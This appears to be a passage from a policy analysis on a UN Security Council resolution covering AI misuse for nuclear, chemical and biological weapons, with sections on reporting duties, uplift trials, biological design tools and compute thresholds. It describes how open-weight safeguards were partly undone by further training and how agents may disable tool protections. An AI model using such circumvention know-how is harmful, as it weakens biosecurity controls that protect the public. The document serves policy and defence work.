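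OpenAI's published figures show how much the volume of reports can depend on whether a duty covers investigated cases or automatic flags. In October 2025 the company said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024, or about two a month. Its investigators had studied these networks closely, and most were involved in scams, hacking or political influence campaigns. In the first half of 2025 alone, OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, or more than 400 a day. American law requires companies to report such material when they know of it, whether or not they have investigated the user. The two figures concern different crimes, so they can't predict the number of weapons reports. But one small office could probably read all the reports if the duty covered only investigated cases, and probably couldn't if it were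 based on automatic flags.

No leading developer appears to publish regular counts of the accounts it closes for weapons-related misuse. These counts would be useful to a regulator even without names, because a sudden rise might mean that a new way around the safeguards was spreading or that the developer had started looking harder. Companies could therefore send anonymous totals of probing incidents and closed accounts every three months, and reserve urgent reports with names for credible attempts.

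### Three ways for states to warn each other

A report to one government helps little if the suspect lives in another country. Existing international systems handle this in three ways.

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. After learning of an urgent health event, officials have 48 hours to assess it with a set of four questions called the decision instrument. They must decide whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it has a significant risk of spreading to other countries, and whether it has a significant risk of leading to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another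 source, it can ask the government about it, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

An official in a small ministry can answer four questions quickly, and officials in two countries will often reach the same answer. But governments may suffer for reporting honestly. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region.

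Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. Workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation before the Soviet Union said anything publicly, two days after the accident. The convention applies when an accident causes or is likely to cause a release of radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country. The state must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must also give the time, place and likely cause of the accident, and any information that would help those countries protect people. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own available at all hours.

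Direct notification suits weapons attempts well, because the endangered country needs the warning most. But a resolution can't rely on fear of discovery to make governments comply. Radiation can reveal an accident that a government has hidden, as it did in Sweden after Chernobyl, but nothing comparable would reveal that a government had ignored a company's report about a would-be poisoner.

Since 1995, states have been able to report theft, loss and smuggling of nuclear and other radioactive material, including failed attempts, to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. Participation is voluntary, and more than 140 states take part. The database holds more than 4,300 incidents since 1993, of which only about 8 per cent had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Participating states can see the details, while the public sees only totals. Such a record can reveal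 patterns that no single country would notice, but it is much less useful for stopping one person, since a state may report late or not at all.

| | Health regulations | 1986 Convention | Trafficking database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Event that may be an international health emergency | Accident with a likely release across a border | Theft, loss, smuggling or an attempt |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | None binding |
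| First recipient | WHO | Affected states, directly or through the IAEA | IAEA |
| Covers failed attempts | No, unless they cause a health event | No | Yes |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding on its parties | Voluntary |

Suppose a Californian developer finds that a user in Brazil is trying to make a biological weapon with DNA from a German supplier. Nobody is ill, so the health regulations probably don't apply, and the two nuclear systems don't cover biology. The United States might warn Brazil and Germany through police or intelligence contacts, but it would have no specific duty to do so.

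A resolution could combine the best features of the three. Officials with credible evidence of an attempt would have 24 hours to directly warn any other country where the person, the materials or the likely target seemed to be. The 1540 Committee, which works by consensus, is far too slow to pass on urgent warnings, but it could collect yearly totals.

The resolution must include an exception for cases where a warning might reach the suspect. The suspect may have friends in the local police, or the government receiving the warning may be secretly supporting the suspect. Governments could misuse this exception to avoid embarrassment, so it should let them delay a warning only while that risk lasts.

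### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries have the most advanced AI companies, agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese statement schedules it "in November 2026".

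Neither statement specifies which incidents count. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A weapons attempt by a private person is deliberate, but neither government is behind it, so the channel would cover it only if the two sides decided to include it.

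Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a more detailed agenda for the November China-US AI dialogue in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two countries to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The Council would face almost the same decisions, although the account did not present these as agreed positions.

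No public report appears to confirm that the US-China AI dialogue planned for November took place. The two governments had set it for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that a separate leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders did meet, and Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them.

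Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a Washington consultancy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even people who expect little from the UN therefore have a reason to support a reporting duty, because officials can't use a hotline to share incidents that companies haven't reported to them. A hotline between two countries also wouldn't alert a third, so it would not have warned Australia.

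### Privacy, false alarms and lawsuits

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and many would object if the company could pass their words to the police. The danger is greater in countries where officials might call a dissident's chemistry questions a weapons attempt. A resolution can limit the use of reports to weapons cases and say that it does not require companies to search messages they don't already examine. American law on child abuse material similarly requires companies to report what they know of but not to search for it. A government could still write a broader law and cite the resolution to justify it, as some did with Resolution 1373, but the resolution's text would not support that justification.

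American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, partly because a bank can be punished for missing a criminal but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. AI developers would also over-report if the law fined them for every misuse attempt they missed. Penalties should apply to a company that knew it had reasonable grounds to report an attempt but did not, and not to one whose staff made an honest misjudgement. Authorities should also tell companies which reports were useful, so that staff can learn what to leave out.

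A company's lawyers may advise against reporting because the report proves that the company knew about a dangerous user. If he later kills someone, the victims' families could use the report in court. The law could protect a company from liability for making a report in good faith, as American law does for banks, and forbid courts from treating the report as an admission of fault. This protection should not cover what the company did before or after reporting, so a developer that reports a terrorist and then keeps helping him should still face prosecution.

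Reports can also spread dangerous information. If a model has given someone a working method, a full transcript would send that method to several governments. The Medicare warning went to an inbox for tips from the public, which would be unsafe for instructions on making a toxin. The first report needs to include only the person's details, the general type of weapon and the reasons for suspicion. The company can keep the technical evidence until a cleared specialist inspects it, and a warning to another state should omit that evidence unless the state needs it to protect people.

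Governments sometimes want secrecy for worse reasons. The released messages show that an official at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have just wanted time to repair the portal, but a ministry could make the same request to hide its mistakes. Publishing yearly totals of reported incidents and attempts would make such mistakes harder to hide without revealing anything useful to a weapon-maker.

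The text below is an illustration and comes from no existing draft. It covers developers and synthesis companies, and keeps urgent reports about people apart from routine statistics:

> *Decides* that all States shall: (a) require developers of covered models, companies that host such models for others, and suppliers of synthetic DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers to report to a national authority, within 24 hours, any conduct by a user or customer that gives them reasonable grounds to believe that a person is trying to make, acquire or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or to help another to do so, or has already done so; (b) require developers of covered models to send the authority, every three months and without identifying users, the number of accounts closed for seeking such help and a description of any serious failure of safeguards; (c) ensure that the authority can receive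 reports securely at all hours and that, within 24 hours of finding a report credible, it warns any State where the person, the materials or the likely target appears to be, delaying only for as long as a warning would endanger life or an investigation; and (d) protect those who report in good faith from liability for doing so, use personal information in reports only to prevent, investigate or prosecute such acts, and restrict access to technical details that could help to make a weapon; shall impose effective penalties for knowing failure to report; and *decides* that a question to a model is not by itself reasonable grounds under (a), and that this paragraph does not require anyone to search communications that they do not otherwise examine;

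## General-purpose models and biological design tools

A resolution has to define which models are "covered", because the duties to test models, guard their weights and report misuse would apply only to those. A definition written for chatbots will miss most biological design tools, while one that included every design tool would put hundreds of harmless university projects under security rules. To set the scope, a drafter needs to know what each kind of system could contribute to a weapon.

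### Guidance and design

People use general-purpose models mainly for advice. A model can explain a published method, find relevant papers and suggest why an experiment failed, which helps people attempt things that specialists already know how to do. With a biological design tool, the user enters a protein or a stretch of genome and gets back a prediction about it or a new sequence. The main worry with these tools is that a skilled user could design something more harmful than what exists in nature.

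Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate biological risk, and AI-assisted pathogen design the gravest in the long term. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* divides the problem similarly. Neither division covers nuclear weapons, for which only general-purpose models are relevant, or chemical weapons, which have their own design tools. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that a small drug-design model took under six hours to propose 40,000 molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, none of which they made.

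The two kinds of system also have different users. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without any training. Many design tools come as code, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists the skills they often require, such as choosing a suitable tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting technical results. Someone with these skills still needs a laboratory, and usually a DNA supplier, to make what they design.

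A small number of companies build the leading general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biology models, though companies are more prominent among the best-known ones. A resolution that covered only developers above a revenue threshold, like the one in California's SB 53, would leave out small academic labs.

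### A laboratory trial with novices

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available help. The best evidence on uplift for novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

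Half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

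The group with AI did somewhat better in other ways. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group for 21 of them. When the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made participants less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

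Novices with AI were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the whole core sequence as those without it, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would finish without AI, about 87 would finish with it, with an interval from 46 to 155.

This is only partly reassuring about the models of that summer. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an increase from about 19 to 40 per cent, but far fewer people finished than they expected, so it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. Participants also received a working laboratory and materials, and did each task separately, so the trial can't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project, with or without AI.

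The trial did not test a worst case either. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone who used the models better might have learned more from them. The models are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

### What developers found in stronger models

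Evidence on the newer models comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 does this, and applied the safeguards for that threshold as if it did.

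The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not meet this threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

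The strongest sign of this came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. No team worked without the model to test that estimate, and six teams are too few for firm conclusions.

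In another trial, five teams developed scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift from the model in most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. They also found that the model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones more likely to work, and that its assessments were too optimistic. Anthropic couldn't test the designs in a laboratory, so the results show that the model helps people write better plans, but not how many of those plans would work.

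*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the successor model, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably stays below the higher threshold. But it criticised the company for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking outsiders to check its claims about these weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticised developers' tests more broadly. It found that the tests make AI-enabled biological risks plausible but do not give strong evidence that amateurs could develop weapons.

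Some private groups have experts, so models that help expert teams are a concern beyond states. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s. It failed with biological weapons, then killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. A resolution on non-State actors should therefore assess a model by how much it helps experts as well as beginners.

### Evidence on design tools

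No one appears to have run a similar trial with design tools, so the evidence is about what the tools can do and who can obtain them. For the *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 tools and sorted them into eight categories by function. They then rated 57 of the most advanced on their misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability.

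RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools red, for high concern, and another 15 amber, which calls for a closer look at the individual tool. Several of the red tools can help with functions such as predicting which mutations might let a pandemic virus evade immunity. More than 60 per cent of the red tools are open source, so at least eight of them cannot be recalled.

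A red rating is a judgement about what a tool might make possible. It doesn't measure how much the tool raises a person's chance of success, and the researchers intended the index partly for choosing tools to test more deeply. A drafter also can't assume that the same share of the other thousand or so tools would be rated red, because the 57 were chosen because they were advanced.

In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI models from the Evo family to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs produced working viruses. This gives some direct evidence that AI-designed genomes can work, so a drafter can't dismiss genome design as theoretical. It doesn't show much about what a terrorist could do, though, because these viruses are harmless to people and the team had expert knowledge and a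 good laboratory.

The two kinds of system differ most in their safeguards. In a survey, Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of frontier language models, but for only 1.4 per cent of the other biology models. The second figure is probably less worrying than it sounds, since a tool that predicts how an industrial enzyme folds, for example, doesn't need a safeguard. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards, because it relied largely on AI to read the papers, and staff reviewed by hand only 72 notable models and every entry that reported a safeguard. It didn't assess whether any of the safeguards work.

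Evo 2, a large genome model released in 2025, is one of the exceptions. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model was poor at tasks involving those viruses. But the institute also published the weights, so anyone can train the model further. Black, Hanke and colleagues did this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), using genomes of viruses that infect people, and recovered part of the missing ability. On one test of predicting immune escape, the altered model scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though a more determined effort might do better. Excluding the data delays misuse but doesn't prevent it, and the study can't show whether the recovered ability would help someone make a weapon.

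### Five models and three compute tests

Most existing definitions rely on training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10²⁶ for AI models in general, but set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Companies developing models above either threshold had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

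The rule of thumb from earlier (six times the weights times the tokens) gives a rough figure for each model. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, each of which counts as a token:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) = 2.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

For a small protein model, take the version of ESM-2 with 650 million weights, which trained on about a trillion tokens:

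$$6 \times (6.5 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{12} = 3.9 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The frontier language model below is the hypothetical one from the discussion of flexible and precise wording, with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion training tokens. The tests also cover two other hypothetical models unnecessarily. One is a language model of the same size whose developer successfully removed dangerous biology and chemistry from the training data. The other has 20 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion nucleotides from crops.

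| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU, 10²⁵ | California, 10²⁶ | 2023 US order, 10²³ for biological data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Not covered, but above the order's general limit |
| Filtered language model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Covered, perhaps needlessly | Covered, perhaps needlessly | Not covered, but above the order's general limit |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Missed | Missed | Covered |
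| Crop genome model | 6 × 10²³ | Not covered | Not covered | Covered needlessly |
| Small protein model | 3.9 × 10²¹ | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Evo 2 would need about four and a half times as much training compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and even then the EU's rules would probably not cover it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it generates language, or images or video from text, and Evo 2 generates DNA. The Commission can designate models below the threshold if they are capable enough, but only if they are general-purpose.

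Some capable language models also fall below the EU's limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the limit.

The 2023 order is the best of these because it is the only one that covers Evo 2, but its phrase "biological sequence data" leaves large gaps. Epoch AI found that the most widely used training dataset in biology is the Protein Data Bank, which records the shapes of proteins, and the third most widely used is ChEMBL, which describes drug-like chemicals. A model trained mainly on either might fall outside the order's test, however large it is. A model trained on 60 per cent ordinary text and 40 per cent genomes might also fall outside it, because its data would not be "primarily" biological.

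A compute test's failure to cover ESM-2 itself may not matter much, but developers have built at least 58 other models on it, by far the most for any base model in the survey. The test would not distinguish a version adapted to predict how a virus escapes immunity from one adapted to improve washing powder. About one in five of the surveyed models is adapted from an existing one, and adapting a model usually takes little extra compute. SB 53 partly addresses this by adding the compute of the original training run to that of later changes, but the total for a small protein model would still be far below the threshold.

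Lowering the general limit enough to cover small protein models would make it far too broad, because it would also cover thousands of language models that are far weaker than today's free chatbots. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, some 80 times as much as the small protein model in the table.

### Agents that operate design tools

The difference in users is already shrinking, because AI agents can run design tools for people who don't know how to use them. An agent is a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models in this role. Many scored around 80 per cent when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design project.

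The researchers then had the agents operate two tools, one that predicts immune escape and one that designs proteins. The agents could run both, but most made mistakes in some attempts, often when handling data. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help. Closed models frequently refused tasks that involved viruses. These were simple exercises at the start of a design process, so they can't show that an agent would produce a working design or that a novice would know how to use it.

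The refusals suggest that the developer of a closed general-purpose model can help limit misuse of design tools it didn't make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI companies, argues that protections inside the tools are unlikely to be enough, because an AI agent may ignore or disable them. It adds that a harmful project may be visible only across many steps, such as running particular tools and opening particular data. Developers would therefore have to monitor what their agents do as well as what users type. None of these safeguards helps when someone runs an open-weight language model and an open design tool on their own computer.

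General-purpose models are also starting to do design work. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Mythos 5, using reasoning alone, outperformed a basic application of ESM-2. This was a single prediction task, and specialised tools may well be better at others. But a resolution that treated general-purpose models only as sources of guidance, and left design to biological design tools, would soon be out of date.

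A resolution should determine coverage by what systems can do together. Suppose a company sells an agent that combines a language model just under the compute limit with three small biology tools. Each part might pass a test by itself, so the company should have to test the whole product as its customers will use it.

### Controlling the training data instead

A compute limit may be based on the wrong input. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data constrain progress in biological AI more than computing power does, perhaps especially for abilities relevant to misuse. If so, a state could control certain datasets without restricting the models. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covers a RAND report from August that proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons, including protection for biological tools and datasets.

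Very little biological data would need protection. The genomes of well-known viruses have been public for years, and no government can recall the copies. Laboratory measurements of how particular changes affect a virus's ability to spread or escape immunity are scarcer and more expensive to produce, and they would be more useful for training a model to make viruses more dangerous. A government could require laboratories to deposit new measurements of this kind in a repository that checks who requests them and why.

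Scientists already accept such checks for patients' genetic records. Users of GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, must identify themselves and agree to its terms, although the purpose is mainly to protect the laboratories that contribute data. At least 38 of the models in Epoch's survey used GISAID. NTI has proposed a framework for access to biological AI tools, based on levels of risk, tiers of access and checks that users are legitimate, and the same arrangement could work for data.

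A test based on training data has a big advantage over one based on compute, because it would cover a small model trained on dangerous data and exclude a huge model trained on wheat data. It also involves fewer decisions, since an official could track a few dozen sensitive datasets much more easily than a thousand models from universities in dozens of countries.

But data controls would do little about language models, which learn from textbooks and papers that anyone can read. Each developer would be responsible for filtering that material before training, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The Evo 2 experiment also used existing virus genomes, so controls on new data would not have prevented it. And the Frontier Model Forum warns that capable AI systems may help users rebuild abilities that a tool's developer deliberately left out.

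Public health researchers would have a more serious complaint, because during an outbreak they need to know within days whether a new variant escapes existing vaccines. A repository that takes three weeks to approve a user could lead to deaths. A data rule should therefore exempt urgent outbreak work and set a short deadline for decisions on all other requests. With those limits, the rule is worth adding to rules on models, but it can't replace them.

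### One threshold, separate tests or coverage by function

A drafter has roughly three ways to define a covered model. The simplest is a single compute threshold for all AI. It would cover the leading general-purpose models, where the evidence of growing uplift is strongest, but it would miss every red-rated design tool unless one turned out to be far larger than any biology model in Epoch's survey. A single threshold is therefore defensible if the Council is concerned only with advice to novices, but a poor choice if it also wants to address biological design.

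Separate tests for each kind of system, as in the 2023 order, would cover the largest biology models without lowering the limit for chatbots, but they would still miss small tools and cover the crop model. Someone would also have to decide which kind each system is, which is getting harder as language models learn to do biological design and agents combine language models with design tools. A developer might avoid the stricter biological limit by adding enough ordinary text to a model's training data.

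Coverage by function would depend on what a model does, whatever its size or type. It would include a model that predicts how to make a pathogen more transmissible but not one that predicts crop yields. This approach fits the evidence best. The index sorted tools by function for much the same reason, but its eight categories are too broad for a legal definition. "Protein engineering", for example, includes research on insulin as well as toxins.

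The developer of a specialised tool usually knows what it does, because the tool was built for a purpose and the paper describes it. But nobody fully knows what a general-purpose model can do until they test it, and a duty to test only those models that have failed a test would be circular. A compute threshold is useful because it triggers the duty to test before anyone knows what the model can do.

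The best definition would therefore cover specialised tools by function and general-purpose models by training compute, and would release models that prove harmless from most duties. The filtered language model would be covered at first and then released in this way. Evo 2 would be covered only if an authority found that it could give significant help, perhaps after further training. A small protein model adapted to predict immune escape would be covered from the start, and the crop model would never be covered. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is a sensible compute trigger because the largest developers already calculate their training compute, although any threshold will need a procedure for changing it.

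Covering models by function would burden useful research. A vaccine researcher's model for predicting how a virus escapes immunity would be covered, and a university laboratory can't run a security programme designed for a company like Google. States should be able to let a university's biosafety committee carry out the tests and choose protections proportionate to the danger. They should also be allowed to exempt tools that only detect or classify pathogens, since these are mostly defensive.

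The following definition is an illustration and comes from no existing draft. It supplies the meaning of "covered model" for the earlier paragraphs on developers, weights and reporting, and adds a limited duty on data:

> *Decides* that, for the purposes of this resolution, "covered model" means: (a) a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including the training of any model from which it was adapted; (b) a model of any size designed or adapted to predict or design changes that would make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, more transmissible, or harder to detect, prevent or treat, or to design highly toxic chemicals; and (c) any other model that its developer knows, or a national authority finds, could significantly help a non-State actor to make or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, by itself or together with other software; *decides* that a model shall cease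 to be covered when tests, including tests after further training for harmful use, satisfy the national authority that it could not give such help, and shall be covered again if anyone adapts it so that it could; *decides* that States may allow recognized research institutions to test their own models under (b) and to protect them in proportion to the risk; and *decides* that all States shall require those who produce new experimental data on the changes described in (b) to share them only with verified users who have a legitimate purpose, with a prompt decision on each request and immediate access for work on an outbreak;

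## Control lists and thresholds that can be updated

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover less of the danger each year after the Council adopted it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, the years until it has fallen tenfold come to

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}.$$

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of six, this would take about 1.3 years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then miss new models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

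### How uncertain the rate is

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale and estimates how much training compute a given score required at different dates. Its central estimate is that the compute required falls sixfold each year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from separating the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. This required families of models that differed only in size, and the researchers had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The three families gave yearly falls of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the researchers distrust the twentyfold figure.

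Estimates in other sources vary almost as widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a two- to sixfold fall each year, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
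|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | High end in *The Closing Window* | 7 months |

The trend may also not follow a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The savings from both depend on the size of the training run, so small models may have improved more slowly than the headline figures suggest. The rate could also rise if AI takes over more of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress with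 fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the runs. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in that result.

None of these estimates measures how much a model helps with weapons, and they leave out some ways to get more ability from little training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that newer methods improve a model after training, while it is answering questions. Ho and colleagues excluded models that learn from a larger model's answers. This technique, called distillation, can give a small model abilities that its own training compute doesn't reflect.

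A second trend, by contrast, will lead developers to ask for a higher limit. The same safety report finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a growing number of ordinary models will exceed any fixed limit. People worried about weapons will ask for a lower one. *The Closing Window* shares their view, and warns that compute limits would stop working altogether if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

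Somebody has to review the evidence and decide each change to the limit. An automatic formula, such as dividing the limit by three every January, would spare the Council these arguments, but the evidence for any particular divisor is weak, and a wrong one would do more damage every year.

### Five ways to keep a rule current

A legal text can make an outside list binding by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A static reference fixes one edition, so later changes to the list have no effect until the lawmaker adopts them. A dynamic reference applies whatever edition is current, so the people who keep the list can change the law.

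The Security Council's October 2006 sanctions on North Korea used static references. Resolution 1718 banned the supply of nuclear and missile items listed in two UN documents, which were copies of lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, two groups of exporting countries. A later revision by either group would not by itself have changed the ban. The resolution also set up a committee of all fifteen Council members, which had 14 days to amend or complete the lists, taking account of a third document on chemical and biological items, according to the UN Security Council's *full text of united nations security council measure 1718*. The committee could add items after that.

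Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions Committee Documents* lists the replacement for the third document under 1 November 2006, 18 days after the Council adopted the resolution. The committee could work this fast because the Council had just voted unanimously and the Australia Group already had a suitable list. But the committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. The chemical and biological list then changed little until March 2016, when the Council directed the committee in Resolution 2270 to update it within 60 days and every year afterwards.

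Two months after the North Korean sanctions, the UN Security Council used the same documents for Iran, but *Resolution 1737 (2006)* left out certain equipment and fuel for light water reactors, the most common kind of nuclear power plant. An AI resolution could similarly adopt the useful parts of an outside standard and leave out the rest. The Council replaced the old editions of the Iran lists in June 2010 by passing a new resolution.

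Resolution 1540 gives its committee no power to update control lists or thresholds, and states keep whatever lists they have. In the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the committee reports to the Security Council, which only "expresses its intention" to take further decisions if needed.

Resolution 2396, which the Security Council adopted in December 2017 on terrorists who travel abroad, is closer to a dynamic reference. It requires states to develop the ability to collect and analyse airline booking records "in furtherance of" the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), without naming an edition. It also urged ICAO to write a new standard for these records. ICAO's governing council adopted one in June 2020, and it applied from 28 February 2021, 38 months after the request. Such standards need a two-thirds vote in the governing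 council and fail if a majority of ICAO's members disapprove. A state can also notify ICAO that its own practice differs. The notice wouldn't release the state from its duty under the resolution, but "in furtherance of" is loose enough that the state could still claim to be complying.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own list, made up of three schedules of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. The treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes. The head of the treaty organisation has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and an executive council of 41 states has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within another 90 days, and it normally takes effect 180 days after that. If even one party objects, the matter goes to a conference of all the parties.

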